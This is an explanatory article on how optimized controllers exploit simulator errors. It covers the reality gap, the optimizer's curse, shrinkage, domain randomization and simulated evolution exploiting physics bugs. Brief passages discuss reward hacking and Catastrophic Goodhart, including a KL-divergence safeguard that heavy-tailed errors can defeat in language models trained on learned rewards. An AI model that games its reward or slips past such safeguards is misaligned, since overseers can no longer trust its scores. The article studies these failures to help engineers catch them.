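# How optimized controllers exploit errors in the simulators they are trained and tested on

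## What it means for a controller to exploit its simulator

Engineers often develop the software that runs a machine by having a computer try many versions in simulation and keep the one that scores best. A simulator is a program that predicts how a physical system will respond to control actions, and every simulator has errors. Model exploitation occurs when the search selects behaviour that scores well only because of such an error. The chosen version then performs badly, sometimes destructively, on the real machine.

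An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how this comes about. An electric motor has to hold a shaft at a target angle while the load keeps knocking it away. The controller is the rule that turns measurements into actions (the reinforcement-learning word for it is "policy"). This one measures the error a hundred times a second and commands a correction equal to the error multiplied by a fixed number *k*, the gain. The simulator matches the motor in every respect except that it omits the actuator's delay. In the simulator a correction takes effect at once, and on the machine it takes effect one step late. With e(t) for the error at step t:

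- Simulator: e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t)
- Machine: e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1)

At each step the controller earns a reward equal to minus the size of the error. The total reward over one run is the return, which training tries to maximize, so the best controller is the one with the smallest total error. For a single knock of size 1, followed over twelve steps, the totals are:

| Gain | Total error in the simulator | Total error on the machine |
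|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.87 | 3.99 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.28 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

In the simulator, gain 1 removes the whole error in one step, and no other gain does better. The load disturbs the shaft at random, so the commands change direction as often as the disturbances do, but this hard, rapid switching carries no penalty. On the machine, the first correction has not yet arrived when the controller takes its next measurement, so it issues the same correction again and the shaft receives two when it needed one. The error then repeats the sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, and the shaft shakes about 17 times a second without settling.

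Real simulators do leave out this delay. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained walking controllers for a small four-legged robot in Bullet, a physics engine that applies motor commands and returns sensor readings instantly. On the real robot, they measured a delay of typically 15 to 19 milliseconds between the walking controller's commands and the sensor readings that reflected them. Controllers trained without the delay often began to oscillate on the robot and then failed.

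### Two ways of searching a model

Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a controller by trial and error to increase its return. For the motor, the program starts with some gain, runs the controller in the simulator, records the return, shifts the gain in the direction that raised the return, and repeats. A walking robot's controller has thousands of adjustable numbers instead of one. Tan and colleagues allowed up to seven million simulated steps for each training run.

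Model predictive control (MPC) searches for actions while the machine runs. At every step, the controller measures the current state, simulates many possible sequences of future actions, and applies only the first action of the sequence with the best predicted return. Each new measurement corrects the starting point of the search but not the model. With the delay-free motor model, MPC would choose a correction equal to the whole error at every step, as the gain-1 controller does.

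Reinforcement learning in a simulator depends on a model of the machine, just as optimal control does. This weakens the contrast drawn in Lee's course notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), in which optimal control starts from a mathematical model and an objective, while reinforcement learning starts from interaction and experience.

That model may be a digital twin, a simulator of one particular installation that engineers keep up to date with measurements from it. A twin of the motor might re-estimate friction every week as the bearings wear. These updates improve only the quantities that the twin already contains, so they would not add a missing delay. The plant's own records might not reveal the omission either. If the motor had always run at the low gain of 0.25, the simulated total error would be within 3% of the measured one, but at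 a gain of 1 the same simulator is wrong by a factor of eight.

### Mismatch and exploitation

The reality gap is any difference between how a controller performs in simulation and how it performs on the real system, though usage varies. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use "reality gap" only for the difference between the two environments and call the difference in return the "performance gap". Much of the difference in performance comes from ordinary mismatch between simulator and reality, which hurts almost any controller. In a typical case described by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, the simulator underestimates friction, as simulators often do, and the resulting motor commands can be too weak to get the robot moving. A controller tuned by hand on the same simulator would have the same problem.

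Exploitation is the part of the gap that optimization itself creates. Its sign is that further optimization keeps raising the simulated score while the real score stalls or falls. The motor passes through both regimes. Going from gain 0.25 to 0.5 improves the total in both columns, so the simulator is inaccurate but still a useful guide. Going from 0.5 to 1 halves the simulated error and more than doubles the real one. (The word "exploit" implies no intent. The search keeps whatever scores well, and has no way to separate a good idea from a lucky error.)

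A single controller's drop in score therefore does little to distinguish the two explanations. At gain 0.5, the total error rises from 2.00 in simulation to 3.28 on the machine, yet this controller is still the best of the three on the machine. Telling the explanations apart requires scoring a heavily optimized controller and a lightly optimized one, each in simulation and on the real system. If both score worse on the real system but keep their order, mismatch is enough to explain the result. If the heavily optimized controller beats the other in simulation but does worse than it on the real system, optimization has gone past the point where the simulator was a reliable guide.

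Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, build their formal definition on this reversal. Write J(A) for the expected return of controller A. Two models of the same system are exploitable, relative to a given task and set of controllers, if the set contains a pair A and B with

J_sim(A) > J_sim(B) and J_real(B) > J_real(A).

The motor controllers with gains 1 and 0.5 are such a pair. The definition is met if the set contains any reversed pair, and the paper proves that rich sets of controllers nearly always do. Engineers worry about the narrower case in which the search picks the controller that performs meaningfully worse on the real system.

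The reversal can also appear during a single training run. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy for a ten-hero battle game entirely inside a learned simulator and tested it in the actual game after every update. In two runs, the policy repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to eight or fewer after another four to six updates, while its results in the simulator improved steadily. This is a single-author preprint about a game, so it isn't direct evidence about hardware. But it shows simulated and real performance diverging during training, which a single before-and-after comparison can't show.

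Symptoms such as rapid switching are a poor substitute for these comparisons because they can have other causes. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a one-dimensional tracking task with no noise or complicated dynamics, where the ideal action equals the remaining distance to the goal. There was no simulator error to exploit, yet their RL controllers tended to learn something close to on-off switching. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the controllers got stuck in a behavior they had learned early in training. To test whether a particular error is responsible, an engineer can repair it in the simulator and train again, as when restoring the missing delay means that gain 1 no longer performs best.

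### Wrong numbers and missing effects

A parameter error is a wrong number in the right equations, such as a friction coefficient that is 20% too low. A structural error is in the equations themselves, which omit or misstate an effect. Aljalbout and colleagues give the battery as an example of a structural error. A motor's torque scales with the voltage it receives, and the voltage sags when the robot draws a lot of current, so a fast movement gets less torque just when it needs more. Simulators rarely model this because the sag depends on the battery's temperature, age and recent use. Muratore and colleagues list the numerical solver as another source of error, because it advances time in discrete steps. Smaller steps reduce the error but take longer to compute.

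The search can exploit either kind of error. A simulated floor with too much grip, for example, has a wrong parameter, and it favours gaits that push off harder than a real floor allows. Engineers can deal with a wrong parameter by measuring it, or by training on many copies of the simulator with the parameter varied at random (domain randomization), so that behaviour that depends on one particular value no longer scores well. Neither remedy works for an effect that the equations leave out. If the simulator doesn't model the motor's delay, engineers can't vary that delay, and no setting of mass or friction will reproduce it.

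When a programmer notices that the equations omit a delay and adds one, the structural error becomes a parameter that a test on the machine can measure. The hard part is suspecting the omission, and the simulated scores don't reveal it.

### Why a final test in the same simulator misses the error

After training, a team will usually test the controller in a last round of simulated trials, perhaps with new starting positions and new random disturbances. These trials can detect a controller that has memorized its training runs, but not one that exploits the simulator, because they use the same equations as training. The gain-1 motor controller would pass ten thousand new trials, since none of them includes a delay.

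Machine learning usually relies on tests with data held back from training, but held-back simulation runs do not provide the same safeguard because they come from the simulator rather than the world. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem with neural-network simulators learned from data. They found that stopping training early based on validation runs was insufficient because the learned model that scored the runs "tends to make consistent mistakes". Checking the model against held-back real data did not solve the problem either, because such a check covers situations like those already in the data, while optimization steers the controller towards situations where data are scarce and the model is poor.

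High average accuracy gives little protection against exploitation. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), a Google Research paper, points out that a model can predict 99% of transitions correctly but fail on a single crucial one that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows that a simulator can completely miss its controllers' failures. Singh trained simulators of a four-legged robot on a recording of 10,000 time steps in which the robot never falls. A separate network in such a simulator predicts whether the simulated robot has fallen, so a simulated count of falls is only a count of that network's guesses. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch on this recording produced controllers that fell over or stood still in an independent physics model. The study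 used no physical robot. Kieto looked for a warning sign inside the learned game and found none. During one collapse, no quantity measured in the simulator correlated with real wins more strongly than 0.37 in either direction, while the correlations for kills and deaths in the real game were stronger than 0.8.

Even so, robotics teams commonly test controllers in the simulator they were trained in. According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), teams tend to settle on one "validation sim" for both training and testing, and once it is mature, supporting another often takes a prohibitive amount of engineering work. A second simulator is worth that work only if its errors are different. If both simulators omit the delay, for example, their results will match but will be wrong about the motor.

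### A wrong simulator and a wrong reward

Exploiting a simulator's errors resembles reward hacking, in which the search exploits a badly written reward. Reward hacking can happen even when the simulator predicts the machine's behaviour perfectly, because the reward favours the wrong behaviour. In an assembly example from *Physical AI* (2026), the simulation counts an insertion as a success because the part reached the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. Scoring the real run with the original reward usually distinguishes the two problems. The shaking motor gets a very low return on the real machine, so its simulator was wrong. If a controller gets the return predicted in simulation and the engineer is still unhappy, the reward is probably at fault. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) describes heating and cooling controllers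 that switch at high frequency for small short-term gains while wearing out valves and dampers. If the reward has no term for wear, it will favour that behaviour even in a perfect simulator, so the paper's remedy is a penalty on abrupt changes of action. A penalty on switching would only have hidden the shaking motor's problem, which was a delay missing from its simulator.

### Where the words come from

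Muratore and colleagues trace concern about this problem to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 1992 about controllers that overfit to effects found only in simulation. The term "reality gap" dates back to at least 1995, when Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey used it in the title of a paper on evolving robot controllers in simulation, although Muratore and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Koos and co-workers with coining it.

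The term "model bias" comes from work on learned models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trace it to control theory and find it in the reinforcement-learning literature from at least the early 2010s, and Kurutach and colleagues cite papers from 1997 for the same idea. As deep neural networks became the usual models, researchers began to write of policies "exploiting" the regions where a model had little data. The phrase "model exploitation" became standard only after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and Janner and colleagues in 2019. The literature on planning calls much the same thing "planner overfitting". A related idea in economics is the Lucas critique of 1976, which holds that a policy rule derived from an estimated model of the economy can fail once people adapt to the rule.

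## Why the best-scoring controller is overrated

Suppose an engineer tests several controllers in an imperfect simulator and keeps the one with the highest score. A controller can score high because it is good or because a simulator error favours it, and choosing the highest score selects for both. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even if the simulator overrates controllers no more often than it underrates them. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about business decisions, but the reasoning applies to any choice based on estimated values.

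The simplest example in "The Optimizer's Curse" has three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that each would be right on average over many repetitions. The decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is below zero only when all three are, which happens one time in eight, so seven times in eight the chosen option looks better than it is. The highest estimate averages 3/(2√π), so the decision maker expects about 0.85 on average from an option worth zero.

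The disappointment grows with the number of options, but each added option increases it by less. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal value: 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With 30 options, the disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

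A short proof in Ben-Haim's notes shows that the effect doesn't depend on normal distributions or equal values. Write v for an option's true value and V for its estimate. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V_c − v_c ≥ V_c − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b.

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than V_c. The errors don't affect which option is b, so its estimate is right on average and the right side averages zero. The left side, the disappointment, must therefore average zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the same truly best option has the highest estimate every time.

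Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that a decision maker may choose as well as the information allows and still overestimate how well the choice will turn out. This becomes a problem when an engineer also uses the winning score to make another decision, such as whether the new controller is good enough to replace the one already running the machine.

### When the options really differ

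Three equal options are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also considered options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with estimation errors of standard deviation 1. Their published figures for this case were wrong because of a mistake in their simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them with much larger ones:

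| Separation Δ | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the corrected figures, the curse fades slowly as the options move further apart. A reader of the 2006 paper alone would conclude that it nearly vanishes once they differ by more than the estimation error. At a separation of 1.0, the decision maker picks the best option almost three times in four but should still expect to lose 0.54.

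Recomputing the case shows that the wrong number, 0.22, is the average amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. The decision maker doesn't always choose the best option, however, and choosing a worse one loses another 0.32 on average. An overrated winner therefore involves two losses, one from a score that no option could deliver and one from not always choosing the best option.

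The table also suggests why the problem gets worse late in training. Early on, some controllers walk and others fall over, so the true differences are large and a rough simulator can rank them. After long optimization, the remaining candidates are all fairly good, so their true differences are small, but the simulator's errors are as large as before. The search is then closer to the case in the top row of the table.

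### Shrinking the winning score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as uncertain evidence and combine it with a prior, a statement of how good such options usually are before anyone tests them. Suppose that true values in the whole population have mean m and standard deviation τ, and that the errors have standard deviation σ. If both follow normal distributions, the best guess at an option's true value is

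m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (score − m).

The fraction in brackets is always less than 1, so the formula moves every score toward the mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If errors vary as much as true values do, the fraction is one half, and an option that scores 4 above the mean probably has a true value only 2 above it, with the other 2 due to luck.

Shrinkage removes the disappointment because it replaces each option's score with the average true value of options with those scores. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. For any set of scores, the adjusted figure for every option is right on average, so it is also right on average for whichever option the decision maker picks.

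If all scores are equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the winner's score without changing which controller wins. If the noise is unequal, shrinkage can also change the winner. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) imagines a research director who tests 2,000 health treatments whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Half of the trials have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half, which have fewer patients, have errors with a standard deviation of 3. Nearly all of the top scores come from the small trials. But the shrinkage factor is 0.5 for the accurate trials and only 0.1 for the small ones, so after the adjustment the ten best prospects almost certainly all come from the accurate trials. An engineer who ranks controllers from a detailed simulator and a crude one in a single list, without adjusting their scores, would make the same mistake, because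 the crude simulator's larger errors would put its controllers at the top.

The weak point of shrinking the scores is the choice of prior. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and the proof in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* holds only if the prior matches the population the options come from. People who are unsure tend to choose a prior that is too wide, which shrinks the scores too little and leaves the best option somewhat overrated. Smith and Winkler suggest estimating the prior's mean partly from the scores.

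Shrinkage is easier for organizations with many comparable results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) evaluated a version of it at Meta Platforms and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. A team with one robot has far less data, and to estimate σ it would have to run a range of controllers on the hardware and compare their scores with the simulated ones.

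### A thousand controllers

In a larger example, using the author's own arithmetic, an engineer tests 1,000 controllers whose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator's errors are independent and also have standard deviation 1. Because variances add, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6 on average. The shrinkage factor is one half, so the winner's true value averages about 2.3.

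If the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead, the standard deviation of the scores rises to √5, or about 2.24, and the winner scores about 7.2. The shrinkage factor falls to one fifth, so the winner's true score is only about 1.4 on average.

| Standard deviation of simulator errors | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

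If a team switched from the second simulator to the third, perhaps for speed, its best score would rise by more than half, but the true value of the controller it selected would fall by more than a third. A high best score is therefore no evidence that a simulator is good, and comparing two simulators by their best scores favours the one with larger errors.

### Scoring the winner a second time

An engineer who has no prior can use a second estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* considers options that each have two unbiased estimates with independent errors. If the decision maker chooses by the first estimate, the second estimate of the chosen option's value is right on average, because its errors did not affect the choice.

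Some reinforcement-learning algorithms use this idea internally. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. To update an estimate, it adds the reward just received to the highest estimate among the actions available next, slightly reduced because it lies in the future. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates biases the result upward, so the optimizer's curse affects every update, even in a flawless simulator. Double Q-learning, proposed by Hado van Hasselt, keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose the next action and the other to estimate that action's value.

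Getting an independent estimate of a controller's performance is much harder when the errors come from the simulator. It takes a run on the real machine or in a second simulator whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. New trials in the same simulator don't provide an independent estimate, because they repeat the error that helped the controller get the best score.

### How simulator errors differ from noise

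The optimizer's curse assumes fresh errors that are zero on average for every option. A simulator doesn't meet this condition because its errors are fixed once someone has written the program. They can favour one kind of controller every time, and repeating the test would not average them out. The delay-free motor simulator, for example, underestimates the total error at all three gains, and most of all at the highest.

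Simulator errors are also shared among controllers. Smith and Winkler expected something similar in business, where every plan for developing an oil field may rest on the same estimate of how much oil is there. In their example, which Ben-Haim reprints, two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner is overrated on average. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half of the time and too low the other half, so the winner's estimate is right on average. A simulator that overstates every controller's score by the same amount would not change their ranking.

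Selection inflates the top score less when the candidates' errors are positively correlated. A thousand slight variations on one walking gait have nearly the same error, so choosing among them offers far fewer chances to pick a gait that scored well by luck than choosing among a thousand unrelated gaits.

The statistical argument, however, leaves out a drawback of shared errors for a search that proceeds by small improvements. When similar controllers have similar errors, the search can reach a large error through a series of small changes, each of which improves the simulated result. If errors were independent, the neighbours of a controller that the simulator overrated would be no more likely to be overrated than any others, and the search could find a large error only by chance. In the motor simulator, the simulated total improves steadily as the gain rises from 0.5 to 1, so an algorithm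 that follows the improvement reaches the worst of the three gains without any luck.

### When more search lowers the real score

When values and errors are normally distributed, testing more controllers never hurts on average. In the example with errors of standard deviation 1, the curse means that the winner is worth, on average, half its score, however many controllers the engineer tests. Its true value therefore rises with its score as the engineer tests more.

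*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) shows that this reassuring result depends on the shape of the error distribution. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) A score of 10 can come from a value of 5 plus an error of 5, or from a value of 0 plus an error of 10. If value and error both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, extreme draws are so rare that the even split is about 70 billion times more likely. A very high score then indicates that the controller is good as well as lucky. If the value is still normally distributed but the probability of a large error x falls only as 1/x⁴, an error of 10 with a value of 0 is about 17,000 times more likely than the even split, and a very high score mostly indicates a large error.

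Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the conditions exactly. They model optimization as keeping only options whose score, V + X, exceeds a threshold t, where V is the true value and X an independent error. The average true value of the surviving options falls back to that of an option picked at random, as t grows without limit, if

- V has a finite mean,
- X is subexponential, meaning that when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it, and
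- the probability of an extreme value shrinks faster than the probability of an equally extreme error, by more than a factor of t.

In the opposite case, errors above t + 1 become negligibly rare compared with errors above t as t grows, as they do when errors are normally distributed. The average true value then rises without limit, provided V has no upper bound.

These are statements about unlimited search, and a finite search can behave differently. Take 1,000 controllers as before, but let the simulator be exact except for one fault that adds 10 points to the score and that each controller has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering. The table sets this beside the normal case (again the author's arithmetic):

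| Controllers tested | Normal errors: score | Normal errors: true value | Rare fault: score | Rare fault: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 13.2 | 3.2 |

With the rare fault, searching 1,000 controllers instead of 100 more than doubles the winning score but cuts the true value from 2.3 to 1.4, which is the pattern that defines exploitation. The true value recovers only after the search has found enough controllers with the fault to choose a good one among them, too late to help an engineer who stops at 1,000. The theorem for light-tailed errors correctly predicts this recovery, and it applies because the fault never adds more than 10 points, so its distribution has no heavy tail.

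A common safeguard is to penalize a controller for departing from a trusted one. The departure is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two controllers give to each action. Kwa and colleagues prove that this safeguard can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A controller can behave like the trusted one almost all the time but, rarely, trigger an enormous error. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while its divergence stays close to zero and its true value doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues studied language models trained on a learned measure of quality, and the two such measures they examined appeared mostly light-tailed. They report no comparable measurement for physics simulators.

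The weakest assumption here is that error and value are independent. One critic argued in a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that the usual worry is that a measure works well in the ordinary circumstances people chose it for but stops tracking the goal elsewhere. Kwa and Thomas accept that real errors are not independent and note that the consequences can then be worse. Independent errors can at most waste the search, since the winner is still no worse on average than a random pick, but dependent errors can make it worse than random. In the motor example, the gain that wins in simulation has a total error of 8.00 on the machine, while a random pick among the three gains would average 5.09.

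### Averaging over many simulators

With domain randomization, an engineer keeps the controller with the best average score over several simulators instead of the best score on one. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) analyses how much this average still overrates the controller.

Write θ for a controller's settings and ξ for a simulator's parameters, drawn at random from a distribution that represents the engineer's uncertainty. J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of controller θ in simulator ξ, and J(θ) is its average over the whole distribution. With only n simulators, the engineer has to work with the sample average

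Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) × [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)].

For any controller fixed in advance, this average is unbiased. The simulation optimization bias is the expected amount by which the best sample average exceeds the best true average:

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ).

The highest sample average, averaged over all draws of n simulators, can't be lower than the best true average. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because taking a maximum is a convex operation and the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. To see this directly, let θ* be the controller with the best true average, J(θ*). On every draw, the highest sample average is at least as high as that of θ*, because θ* is one of the candidates. The sample average of θ* has mean J(θ*) over all draws, so the mean of the highest sample average must be at least J(θ*).

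An invented example makes the size of the bias visible. A robot will have to walk on a floor that is equally likely to be grippy or slippery, and the engineer has three gaits to choose from:

| Gait | Grippy floor | Slippery floor | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Long stride | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Skating | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With one simulator, some specialized gait always scores 10, so the bias is 10 − 6 = 4. With two simulators, half of the draws contain the same floor twice, and a specialized gait scores 10. The other half contain both floors, and the careful gait has the best score, 6. The best score averages 8, so the bias falls to 2. It is 1.5 with three simulators and about 0.5 with ten.

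The decrease holds for any number of simulators. A controller's average score over three simulators equals the average of its scores over the three pairs. On each pair, it can't do better than the controller that is best for that pair. The best score on three simulators is therefore at most the average of the best scores on the three pairs, so its expected value can't exceed the expected best score on two. The same argument applies when going from n simulators to n + 1. In an example by Muratore and colleagues, the task is to set a catapult's spring for the lowest possible shot without knowing whether the catapult is on Mars or Venus. After optimization over 30 random draws, the bias was still about 0.91 metres.

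The bias accounts for only part of the disappointment. With a single floor simulator, the winning gait scores 10 but is truly worth 5. Of the 5 points lost, 4 are simulation optimization bias. The other point is what the engineer loses by not picking the careful gait, a loss that Muratore and colleagues call the optimality gap. Smith and Winkler's corrected figure splits the same way, into a bias of 0.22 and an optimality gap of 0.32. Because engineers can't compute the bias directly, Muratore and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the optimality gap and stop training once it is small enough. They tested this rule on two balancing machines.

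Using more simulators removes the bias only relative to the distribution the engineer chose. In the mathematics, reality is one more draw from that distribution. That is a fair description when a simulator's parameter is wrong but the true value lies within the chosen range. It is false when the simulators leave out an effect, such as the motor's delay.

### Why almost every imperfect model can reverse a ranking

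*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation using pairs of controllers that the simulator ranks in the opposite order from their real performance, not using averages or distributions. It examines how much an engineer would have to restrict the controllers to rule out such reversals.

The main theorem covers sets of controllers that choose each action with some probability. The set must contain an open subset, meaning that it includes some controller and every sufficiently small adjustment of that controller's probabilities. This holds when a training algorithm can fine-tune all the probabilities freely. On any such set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all controllers identically or one of them gives every controller the same return. An engineer who wants a useful simulator with no reversals would therefore need one that ranks every controller exactly as reality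 does.

The proof compares the directions in which a small change to a controller raises the return fastest in each model. If the two directions differ, some small adjustment raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, so the controllers before and after the adjustment form a reversed pair. Reversed pairs are therefore absent only if the two directions coincide at every controller, and the paper proves that both models must then rank all controllers alike. This last step works because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

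Limiting the search to good controllers doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the set of all controllers whose return is within a given distance of the best. It also applies to controllers that are almost deterministic. A short list of finished controllers contains no open subset and may be free of reversals, as with the motor gains 0.25 and 0.5, but the paper found no general condition that guarantees this. Simulators are harder to deal with than rewards in this respect. Apart from degenerate cases, any finite list of controllers has some imperfect but useful reward function that produces no reversals, whereas the paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for models.

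The theorem proves that reversed pairs exist, but not that training finds them. The two controllers in a pair might differ by a millionth of a point, or training might never reach either one. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles and motor torques vary continuously. The theorem rules out a guarantee that an imperfect simulator ranks every pair of controllers correctly, but leaves open how often reversals affect real training.

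### How far ahead a model can be trusted

The paper defines a stricter version to exclude trivial reversals. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of controllers in opposite orders and the controllers' returns differ by more than ε in each model. Whether this can happen depends on how wrong the model is and how far into the future the return extends.

The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. The model's error, δ, is a worst case. For each state and action, the two models assign probabilities to what happens next, and δ is the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any set of outcomes, in whichever state and for whichever action it is greatest. The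 safe horizon is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the effective horizon is no longer than H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of controllers.

For ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.001 gives about 33. For a controller that acts a hundred times a second, these horizons last 0.11 and 0.33 seconds. Making the model ten times more accurate only triples the horizon, because a longer run has more steps at which the model can go wrong, and each wrong step affects more of the rewards that follow. A horizon of one second would require an error of about 0.0001.

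The bound is tight, meaning that any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one pair of models with the same error. It supports planning over fewer steps when the model is poor, a practice the paper traces to work by Jiang and colleagues in 2015. However, a controller with a short horizon gives little weight to later consequences. One that plans about a tenth of a second ahead may save effort now in a way that makes it fall half a second later.

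In practice, δ is hard to determine because nobody can measure the error for every state and action of a real machine. A single badly modelled situation also sets δ for the whole model, even if no sensible controller would ever enter it. Finally, δ ignores how far apart two predictions are. If a simulator predicts with certainty that a joint will move to 30.0 degrees and it always moves to 30.1, the simulated and real joints share no possible outcome, so δ takes its maximum value of 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps. The motor would have the same two-step horizon if its angles were rounded to a fine grid, although the delay-free simulator ranks gains 0.25 and 0.5 correctly over twelve steps.

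## Walking gaits that worked only in simulation

Mathematics can prove that an imperfect simulator contains errors a search could use, but we learn which errors searches actually find only by running them. Some of the earliest evidence comes from simulated evolution, in which a program starts with random candidates, scores each one in the simulator, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts, selected from 90 submissions, of such experiments that surprised the people running them. Because the cases were chosen for being surprising, the collection shows what kinds of error a search can find but not how often it finds one.

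### How a small body gained free energy

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the networks that moved their joints. Some of his early swimmers were impossibly fast. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each time step. This was accurate enough for ordinary movement, but when a creature twitched a small body part quickly, the errors added up to a push that the water could not have supplied. Some of the jumping creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims corrected the faults, the creatures evolved physically possible ways of moving.

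Nick Cheney and colleagues later found a related error in a simulator of soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, the simulator adjusted its time step, using shorter steps for bodies with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and longer steps for bodies with few. During these longer steps, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected contact. The simulator then pushed them out, adding energy that the robot had not supplied.

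A simplified calculation, invented for illustration, shows where such energy comes from. A cell hits the ground at 1 m/s. The simulated ground acts as a perfect spring, which accelerates the cell upward by 2.5 m/s² for every millimetre of depth, and the calculation ignores gravity. A real spring of this kind would return the cell at 1 m/s, the speed at which it arrived. The program uses Euler's method with steps of 10 milliseconds, so the depth and speed at the start of a step apply to the whole step:

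| Time (ms) | Depth in the ground (mm) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 down |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 down |
| 20 | 20 | 0.75 down |
| 30 | 27.5 | 0.25 down |
| 40 | 30 | 0.44 up |
| 50 | 25.6 | 1.19 up |
| 60 | 13.8 | 1.83 up |
| 70 | out of the ground | 2.17 up |

In the first step the cell travels 10 mm into the ground and meets no resistance, because it was still at the surface when the step began. For the rest of the way down, the push is too weak because it corresponds to a shallower depth that the cell has already passed. On the way up, the earlier depth is the greater one, so the push is too strong. The cell leaves with 4.7 times the energy it arrived with. With steps of 1 millisecond, the same program would return it at 1.08 m/s.

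The search can find this error by chance. Random changes produce some creatures with fewer cells, and these get a longer time step. Each contact with the ground then gives them a kick, so they travel further than creatures that have to push themselves along. The program copies them, so the next generation contains more small bodies. In Cheney's simulator, the result was a creature of only a few cells that vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed the rule for setting the time step.

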